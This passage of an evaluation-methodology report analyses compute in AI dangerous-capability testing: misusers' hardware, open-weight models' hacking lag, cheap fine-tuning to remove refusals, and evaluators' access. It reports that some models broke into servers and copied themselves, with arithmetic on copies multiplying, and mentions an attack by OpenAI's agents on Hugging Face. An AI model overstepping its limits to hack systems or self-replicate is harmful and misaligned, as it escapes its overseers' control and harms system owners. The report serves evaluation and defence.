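They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, and they set the third to 6.5. The second term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

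To see how close AI is to this threshold, they use a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from a model of early 2025 is 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4 percent per point.

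The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is less secure than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when gains from every stage of training are counted. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, which is below their 9 percent. But the threshold could also be higher, because the 6.5 comes from the effect of more training compute. If many algorithms work well only with more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, better algorithms alone would have a smaller effect.

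One advantage of the survey over a benchmark is that the researchers who answered it already work within a real company's compute limits. On this account, a small test overestimates lasting acceleration. Agents do best on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with little compute, such as making a given program faster, and these are only part of model development. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and agents make one of them 50 times as efficient, overall efficiency improves by a factor of 1.96. Progress would speed up and then slow down, unless agents also learned to improve the other process.

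Agents also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless a company buys more chips, running agents leaves fewer for experiments.

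## What hardware would a misuser, or a model acting on its own, have?

A developer's own researchers have far more hardware than a standard test provides, but most criminals have much less. Evaluators must decide whose hardware the test represents before they can interpret a dangerous-capability result. The table gives rough estimates for four cases.

| Who runs the model | Hardware | Memory | Tokens written per day | Cost per day |
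|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person at home | One RTX 5090, a gaming GPU | 32 GB | 3.6 million | $6 |
| A group renting cloud chips | Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 86 million | $480–770 |
| A state or a large developer | 75,000 H200s | 10.6 million GB | 810 billion | $4.5–7.2 million |
| A model running copies of itself, per copy | One A100 | 80 GB | 2 million | $24–48 |

### Where the estimates come from

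Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025. Spread over two years, that is about $3.40 a day, and electricity adds about $2.80 a day if the card draws 575 watts around the clock at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI estimates that the card can hold a 4-bit model of up to about 40 billion parameters with 8,000 tokens of text. With 20,000 tokens, the same assumptions lower the limit to about 25 billion. That limit is probably too low, because Epoch AI assumes a key-value cache about five times as large as Llama 3.1 70B would need at the same precision.

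The rental prices come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which puts two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour and one A100 at $1 to $2, as of May 2026. The table uses the H100 price for H200s, which probably cost somewhat more. Eight H200s can hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. The token estimate assumes they serve 20 agents at 50 tokens per second each, which would use roughly a third of their memory bandwidth.

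States vary enormously in the hardware they can get, so the third row is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, $3 billion buys 75,000 GPUs. The largest developers can get many more. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s.

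The last row assumes a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The rent matters only if the model has to pay for its hardware, which it would not if it broke into someone else's server.

### A day's work on one GPU

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran small models as agents on a single GPU. The most successful on hard tasks was an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters. It wrote 41.5 tokens per second, so in a day it could write

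41.5 × 86,400 = 3.6 million tokens

An agent also rereads its earlier text at every step, and many evaluators count those tokens too. On the hard tasks, this model's median run wrote about 150,000 tokens but processed 11.2 million, in 4,381 seconds. At that rate, the total for a day is

11.2 million ÷ 4,381 × 86,400 = 221 million tokens

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attack on a simulated network. One GPU could process that many tokens as input in about 11 hours, but would need 28 days to generate them. Most of AISI's tokens are probably reread text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices, which would be implausibly low if the model had to generate them all. So a patient person with one GPU could use that many tokens, but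 only with a much smaller model.

Eleven hours of electricity for the card costs about $1.25, almost the same as the DeepSeek run, so a misuser would not choose a home GPU to save money. The advantage of a home GPU is that no company can monitor the requests or close the account.

### What agents on one GPU achieved

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether local agents could reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and succeeded if it produced an input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one. Twelve configurations of Qwen models attempted ten tasks three times each and succeeded in 211 of the 360 runs.

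Most of the successes came from six easier tasks, including two that almost any input would solve. On the four hard tasks, the agents succeeded in 27 of 144 runs. The best configuration succeeded in 8 of its 12 runs, and no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded in any.

The researchers call their GPU a consumer card, but the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as an RTX 5090. The best model's parameters alone take 27 gigabytes, which would leave little room for the cache on an RTX 5090. Only four of the twelve configurations would fit comfortably on that card, and together they solved 2 of 48 hard runs. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 might do much better, since compression to 4 bits did not noticeably hurt its predecessor, but the study did not include one.

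The study's two-hour time limit also lowered some scores. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.8 ran out of time in seven of its 12 hard runs and solved four. The 8-bit version, which generates text almost twice as fast, solved eight, and two of the additional successes would have taken more than two hours at the 16-bit version's speed. A person at home can leave the computer running overnight, so the slower version's score is a poor guide to what they could achieve.

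These tasks give the agent a description of a known flaw, so they are weak evidence about whether it can find new flaws or attack a defended network.

### How long frontier abilities take to spread

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer GPU with the best models of any size. The smaller models lagged by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on an index that combines several benchmarks, and 12.4 on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI concludes that frontier performance reaches a consumer GPU within 6 to 12 months.

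That comparison uses models released up to August 2025. Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The estimate assumes 8,000 tokens of text, far too few for most long agent runs, so it provides little evidence about tasks such as hacking a network.

A group that can rent eight H200s has a wider choice of models. In July 2026 AISI compared two of them with earlier closed models on hacking tasks:

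| Open-weight model | Comparable model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | About as far as Opus 4.5, released less than 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro must lag by more than seven months on the simulated network, because it did worse there than a model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

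The token budget is unlikely to explain the short lag between open-weight and closed models. Some newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget could have made the open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks, but the same closed models remained the closest matches when it raised the budget to 50 million. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adapt the tests to bring out their best performance.

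CAISI likewise judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but rated it below closed models such as Opus 4.8. In October 2026, Epoch AI used the newer GLM-5.3 to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 6 to 7 months on its own index of hacking ability. On general ability, it finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The longer lag on hacking suggests that a general index is a poor substitute for a direct test of the dangerous ability.

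All these estimates give the age of a closed model that an open-weight model has already matched. Open-weight models may take more or less time to match today's best closed models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

### Two effects of better efficiency

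Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of more efficient AI development. More actors can reach a given ability because it takes less compute, and the actors with the most compute can use the improved methods to reach new abilities first. Better efficiency therefore spreads existing dangers but doesn't necessarily bring latecomers closer to the leaders.

Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. If an actor has 1/R of the leader's compute and can use the same methods, it will reach the leader's present ability after

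delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(6)

A tenfold compute disadvantage delays an actor by about 1.3 years, a hundredfold one by 2.6 years and a thousandfold one by 3.9 years. By then, a leader with unchanged compute could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much compute, respectively, at the start. The delays would be longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, many improvements work best at large scale.

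The open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months is much shorter. In the formula, it corresponds to a disadvantage of only 1.8 to 2.8 times. No criminal group could get that close by training its own model. It gets the ability when a well-funded company publishes a model's parameters, and then needs only enough hardware to run the model.

### Prices per token and per completed task

Running a model of a given ability also becomes cheaper. Epoch AI reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at different rates for different tasks. But price per token can be misleading, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same work.

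Estimates that account for token use also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Ruiloba Portilla calculates the cost of running a whole index of benchmarks at a given score and finds that it falls by a median factor of 73 per year. His result depends heavily on the method. Weighting the most precise trend lines more heavily raises the factor to 32,000, and leaving out one group distorted by an expensive early reasoning model lowers that to 27. The lower estimates are a safer basis for planning, but even a factor of 5 per year would cut the cost of a $10,000 attack to $400 in two years.

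For a misuser, failed attempts are part of the price:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A newer model can use more tokens per attempt but fewer per success. On García-Carrasco and colleagues' hard tasks, the median run of Qwen's 16-bit, 27-billion-parameter model grew from 3.8 million tokens in version 3.5 to 12.4 million in version 3.8. The tokens used per success fell from 67 million to 25 million because the newer version succeeded four times as often. The 4-billion-parameter model used about 10 million tokens per run and never succeeded, so it would not have been useful for these tasks at any price per token.

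AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task to Opus 4.6's $15.17, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 to Opus 4.5's $12.50. These figures exclude tasks that the cheaper model sometimes fails, but a low price can still make up for poor reliability on those tasks. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed an attack in 2 percent of its $1.19 runs and Opus 4.6 completed it in half of its $85 runs. A completed attack would cost about $60 on average with DeepSeek and $170 with Opus. The comparison changes if failures alert the defenders, or if the cheaper model cannot do the task at all.

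The newest abilities can still be expensive even as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* points out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. The first actors to use a new ability may therefore pay a high price that later ones avoid, which fits Pilz, Heim and Brown's distinction.

### Further training by a misuser

Someone who has a model's parameters can also train it further to improve a particular skill or to remove its refusals, which AISI notes is often easy. Evaluators also have to decide how much training compute to assume, and two studies from 2025 chose very different amounts.

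Wei and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker with 8 H100 GPU-hours to improve a hacking agent, through further training or other methods. The agent's success rate on a set of capture-the-flag exercises rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting level. At the rental prices above, that much computing time costs $20 to $32.

In its worst-case study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI assumed an attacker with far better resources, since it used its own training systems. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk.

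The two results are compatible, because a small budget can noticeably improve a weak agent even if a large budget may not bring it up to the level of a much stronger model. OpenAI's finding applies only to the model it tested, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025. García-Carrasco and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a 7-billion-parameter model, trained to attack simulated networks, performed about as well at this as commercial models that were much larger.

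Rules based on training compute would be unlikely to catch this kind of work. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, to prohibit further training above 10²³ operations. An H100 can do at most 5.7 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations in 8 hours, less than a thousandth of that limit.

AISI's lag estimate and the scores from García-Carrasco and colleagues both come from models as their developers released them. A misuser who trained a model further might get better results on the same hardware, so the scores are not upper limits.

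### Hardware in self-replication tests

A self-replication test asks a model to start a working copy of itself on another machine, so it assumes that a suitable machine exists. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) used isolated containers on one physical server, and the model already had access to the target. Air and colleagues report that a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 percent of the time in that experiment.

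*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examined a different route, in which a model writes the program and training material for its successor instead of copying a file. Most of its experiments used models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train a new one in every generation. A 27-billion-parameter model is more than 20,000 times as large as the largest of these. The experiments test whether the process can work in principle, but they provide almost no evidence that a model of a dangerous size could get enough hardware to do it.

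Air and colleagues made the task more realistic by requiring the model to break into the target first. The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Hardware | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The newest small model did better than one that needs twice as many GPUs, so a misuser can gain more by waiting for better models than by buying hardware. Air and colleagues say models of this size can run on consumer GPUs. They base this on Epoch AI's memory estimate, as all their own runs used data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

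Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced a working copy of another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in 81 percent of runs. It could not copy itself because it had no access to its own parameters. The result is evidence that Opus can break into a simple target and install a model there. The runs did not test whether Opus could obtain its own parameters or find enough hardware to run them.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four rented machines on three continents. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers had provided a large GPU on every machine and an easy vulnerability on each of the three targets, and had made sure each copy could find the next target at a known address.

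To see how much this assumption matters, suppose each copy makes one attempt per hour and succeeds a third of the time. If the supply of such targets were unlimited, one copy would become roughly a thousand within a day, but if there were no suitable targets, there would still be only one copy, whatever its success rate. Air and colleagues believe finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. Their targets also lacked the defences that real systems usually have.

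A thousand copies could together write about 2 billion tokens a day, over 20 times as many as the rented H200s in the first table. They could also combine their GPUs to run a larger model, with some of its layers on each machine, but it would be slow because every token would have to pass between machines over the internet. If the copies worked separately, they would be equivalent to many parallel attempts by a small model. Testing one copy can therefore underestimate what the group can do on tasks where repeated attempts help, but more copies may add little on tasks that the small model cannot do.

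The limits of the test may also have lowered the success rates. After breaking in, the open-weight models had to start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Runs that failed after that point usually did so because the context window filled up or a file transfer timed out. Air and colleagues do not attribute these later failures to a lack of ability, so a longer time limit or a better scaffold might have produced more copies on the same GPUs.

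## Can outside evaluators get the hardware a full test needs?

If the developer has published a model's parameters, an outside evaluator can rent chips and host the model. Otherwise, every request goes to the developer's servers, and the developer controls the chips, the numerical precision, the speed and the number of requests per minute. Hosting gives the evaluator that control, but it costs money and the evaluator can introduce new faults.

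### Hosting DeepSeek-V4-Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the developer's recommended settings for context length, output length, sampling, system prompt and thinking mode. It checked its hosting by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

That check would catch a serious fault, such as a damaged parameter file or a wrong prompt format, because either would lower the score on hard science questions. It would probably miss a small fault, because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, each worth half a point, and two correct setups can easily differ by a point or two. It would also miss faults that affect only agents, such as software that misreads the model's tool calls or fails when the context gets very long.

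The check matters because DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek-V4-Pro level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score, so a badly configured server is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of benchmarks explains much of it, because DeepSeek's report left out several on which the model did poorly. One of these was CAISI's hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI had no published hacking score to reproduce. CAISI gave all models the same scaffold and token budgets, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show what DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do with more tokens.

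Even with its own hosting, CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on this model and estimated the full score, 32 percent, with a statistical model:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

θ is the model's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Once other models' results have fixed the difficulties, a subset of tasks is enough to estimate θ and predict the rest. The method describes ability with a single number, so it can be wrong about a model that is unusually good at one kind of hacking and poor at others.

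### Kimi K3 before its parameters were public

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised its parameters by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint test on 23 July, four days before that deadline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

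The institutes don't say what the problem was. AISI did not use the developers' own services when it tested other open-weight models. But before Kimi K3's parameters were released, other companies would normally have had no copy to host. The institutes may have had to choose between Moonshot's servers and a smaller test, but this is only a guess. They also had little time. CAISI published its test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, five weeks after that model's release. That test covered eight benchmarks in four fields.

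The overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based on one benchmark, ExploitBench. It has 41 tasks, each built around a real vulnerability in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. The Decoder reports scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models.

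The institutes note that Kimi K3's overall estimate has a wider confidence interval than the others, which draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking. If all tasks were equally informative, an estimate from 41 tasks would have an interval about 2.6 times as wide as one from the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. The interval also can't account for kinds of hacking that ExploitBench doesn't test.

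Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. After 41 failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate on such tasks is below about 7 percent. This result places Kimi K3 far behind the leaders but doesn't show that it cannot write a complete exploit.

On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens. The two best models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

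One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, ten attempts would all fail 35 percent of the time, and five attempts would all fail 59 percent of the time. The institutes concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They could easily have missed this with fewer attempts.

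### Tests after the release

Forkast reports that Moonshot published the parameters on 27 July as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. That is too large for a server with eight H200s, which hold 1.128 terabytes. Twelve H200s could store the file, but an evaluator would more likely rent two eight-chip servers, which would leave about 700 gigabytes for the key-value cache. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, the two servers would cost roughly $960 to $1,540 a day, whether or not a test is running.

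Precision is less of a problem than it might seem. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit parameters and describes training that took the compression into account. An evaluator who hosts the published files therefore tests the format the developer intended, not a version somebody compressed later.

The security company Irregular ran a broader hacking test on a copy it hosted itself. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers three sets of tasks:

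- Atomic Tasks, which test separate technical skills. Kimi K3 solved several hard ones, including attacks on browsers and on groups of machines.
- CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks with many stages. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve one.
- FrontierCyber, which asks for new vulnerabilities in real software. Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

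These results support the institutes' ranking of Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models, and they cover kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out. But Irregular gives no success rates for Kimi K3 and doesn't describe the hardware or token budget, so readers can't tell whether a larger budget would have produced a success on FrontierCyber.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper about another family of models, used Kimi K3 for comparison on 88 sets of chat tasks and 311 agent tasks. It tested whether models refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation, not how well they can hack. AISI said in July that it planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the parameters were released. When the two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, they still based the overall estimate on ExploitBench alone.

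The same delay occurred with the next version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot launched the model on its own service in October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but outsiders could not check this at launch. An open-weight model can therefore be as hard to test as a closed one in its first days or weeks, when many people want an independent result.

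### What a full test costs

For hacking tasks, the computation itself is fairly cheap. AISI paid about $10 per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. A programme that gives ten models five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's capture-the-flag set, would cost

71 × 5 × 10 = 3,550 runs × $10 = $35,500

The table compares this with other tests. The totals for The Last Ones assume ten runs per model, and the FrontierMath Erdős figures are for the main benchmark run at the model's actual prices.

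| Test | Cost per run | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 hacking tasks, ten models | about $10 | 3,550 | $35,500 |
| The same tasks at AISI's maximum | $60 | 3,550 | $213,000 |
| The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 | $85 | 10 | $850 |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | $46 | 10 | $460 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | about $545 | 68 | $37,000 |

The $35,500 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. AISI's average comes from a particular set of tasks and models, and it depends on how many runs succeed early. Prices also differ between models. The run that costs $85 with Opus 4.6 costs $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at advertised prices, though AISI warns that the real costs may differ. Irregular's costs, which AISI also reports, ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest, with a limit of 1,000 turns. The calculation leaves out salaries, sandboxes, trial runs and elicitation,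 which may well cost more than the tokens.

Ruling out a 2 percent chance of success takes 149 attempts per task instead of five. With that many attempts, the 71 tasks would cost about $106,000 for one model and over $1 million for ten. A government institute could afford to test one important model this way, but a university group probably could not.

Tests of AI research also require chips for the agent's experiments. Giving one agent 1,000 H200s for a day would cost $60,000 to $96,000 at the same rental prices, and five attempts would cost $300,000 to $480,000. An outside evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with a developer's cluster will usually have to borrow one from the developer.

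### Depending on the developer's servers

To run a full test of a closed model, an evaluator needs a high enough rate limit from the developer as well as enough money. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator one week with a new model. Running the 71 tasks with five attempts each could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, so the evaluator would need a rate limit of about 1.8 million tokens per minute around the clock. If the developer allowed a tenth of that, the evaluator would have to cut either the number of attempts or the tokens per attempt.

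The evaluator may also need the developer to change the service. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden part of the models' ability. An ordinary customer cannot switch these safeguards off. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the released version may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

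Some evaluators had gained deeper access by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the developers used the models. But the developers decided which of that information METR could publish.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that evaluators need control over their infrastructure as well as access to it. They count computing credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them, but count a research grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In each joint test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.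 Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for one of the tests, but there is no record that it ran a model.

African projects that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But control also matters in practice, because an institute that cannot run the model cannot check whether a low score came from the model or from somebody else's settings.

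### What developers have promised since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes access like an employee's, with permission to observe training and talk to staff. Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, while non-profits in planned pilots would use their own funding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for assessors later that month, which included time to fix problems before publication.

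Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still don't have access to the model's architecture. "Company hardware" may mean only the computers on their desks. If METR's access to the cluster also matches that of the internal teams, it could run large tests there, but the description doesn't specify how much compute it would have.

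METR published its first results from this arrangement on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic also treats information about compute as commercially sensitive. An evaluator might therefore get enough hardware for a thorough test but be unable to publish the hardware profile that others need to interpret the score.

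OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI explicitly promises them "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing".
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". It can sample versions of the model from that run and design its own experiments.
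- Goodfire will use its own software to analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.

Only Apollo's terms mention compute, and they set no amount. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that OpenAI itself describes METR's assignment as narrower than METR proposed. METR's stated ideal is access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

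An evaluation team embedded with the developer can use the same chips and software as the developer, which solves some of the problems of testing a closed model from outside. By Adan and colleagues' standard, however, the team's control would still be partial at best, because the developer can reduce its allocation or end the arrangement. OpenAI's first assessments also concern alignment and safeguards, so extra compute for them would not by itself test more fully what the models can do in hacking or biology.

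Outside evaluators can be short of time as well as chips. METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

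## How do evaluators choose and justify their compute budgets?

Every evaluator has to decide how much computation to allow per attempt. Tests of hacking skill in 2026 allowed between 2.5 million and 100 million tokens. Evaluators can justify a budget by raising it until the score stops rising, matching what a likely attacker could afford or what a human expert would cost, giving every model the same amount, or choosing the amount with the lowest cost per success. These methods can lead to very different budgets for the same test.

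### Spending until the score stops rising

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The natural rule for that purpose is to raise the compute budget until scores level off.

The rule gives no stopping point for curves that don't flatten at any budget an evaluator has tried, such as those for AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

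A more practical rule is to stop when further spending could not change the decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model solved 50 percent of the tasks. The model solves 30 percent at 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 points each time the budget doubles. If that trend continued, it would need about 13 times the budget, or 650 million tokens, to reach 50 percent. At $0.20 per million tokens, that is about $130 per attempt. An attacker could easily pay this, so the evaluator shouldn't treat the 30 percent as reassuring. Stopping would be easier to defend if each attempt cost $10 million.

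A flat curve can also be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time can produce an apparent plateau. Besides the total budget, their main experiment limited a model to 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the scaffold called it. They chose that number because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, but they also applied it to software and mathematics tasks, where the best value may differ. A curve could then flatten because each reasoning step was too short, even with plenty of tokens left in the total budget.

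### Matching an attacker

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify their protocol by the purpose of the test, how people will use the model, or the actor they mean to represent. Evaluators can use large compute budgets to measure what a well-resourced actor could achieve and small ones to measure how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm, given the money, expertise and infrastructure the actor already has. It recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

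To turn this into a budget, an evaluator needs a figure for the actor's resources. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one target. This definition describes attacks on an organisation and doesn't set test budgets, but its figures can be used to estimate one. A group that spent a tenth of the €1 million on computation could pay for about 10,000 attempts at AISI's average of $10 each, treating a euro as a dollar. By comparison, AISI's capture-the-flag test made 355 attempts per model across 71 tasks.

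An actor's budget is a total that can be spent on longer attempts or more of them. An evaluator who matches only the length of one attempt leaves out most of what an actor who can afford many attempts could do. For a person with $20, two attempts of $10 would be a fair match. The choice of actor affects the budget far more than any technical detail of the test, and evaluators who don't name the actor leave readers to guess whose resources the budget represents.

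### Matching a human expert

Evaluators can also base a budget on what it would cost to hire a person for the same task. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. An attempt with Opus 4.6 costs $85 for 100 million tokens, so $2,000 would buy 23 attempts, or one attempt of about 2.4 billion tokens. By this standard, the usual limit of 100 million tokens is low.

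One advantage of the rule is that the budget grows with the length of the task, whereas a fixed cap gives a ten-minute exercise and a week-long attack the same allowance. Evaluators also learn whether a model can do the work more cheaply than a person.

But for dangerous capabilities, the price of an expert is a poor upper limit on compute spending. Many people who would misuse a model cannot hire a skilled hacker or biologist at any wage, because they have no contacts or the expert would refuse. Such a person might pay well over $2,000 for a model that does the work. The rule also doesn't work for tasks that no human has completed.

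Evaluators already use human completion times for purposes other than setting compute budgets. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that human experts did the same tasks for comparison and that the agents had a budget of both time and tokens. The human results show how hard a task is, but an evaluator also needs a wage and a token price to derive a budget from them.

### Equal budgets for a fair comparison

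When CAISI compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with American models, it gave every model a budget of 1 million weighted tokens per attempt on its hacking challenges and on PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in another language. CAISI says it used equal budgets to make the results comparable, but any other equal amount would have served the same purpose.

A weighted total counts some kinds of token more heavily than others. This makes sense because rereading stored text costs much less than writing new text. CAISI defines its weights in an appendix to an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The prices in its V4 Pro report show how much the choice of weights can matter:

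| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
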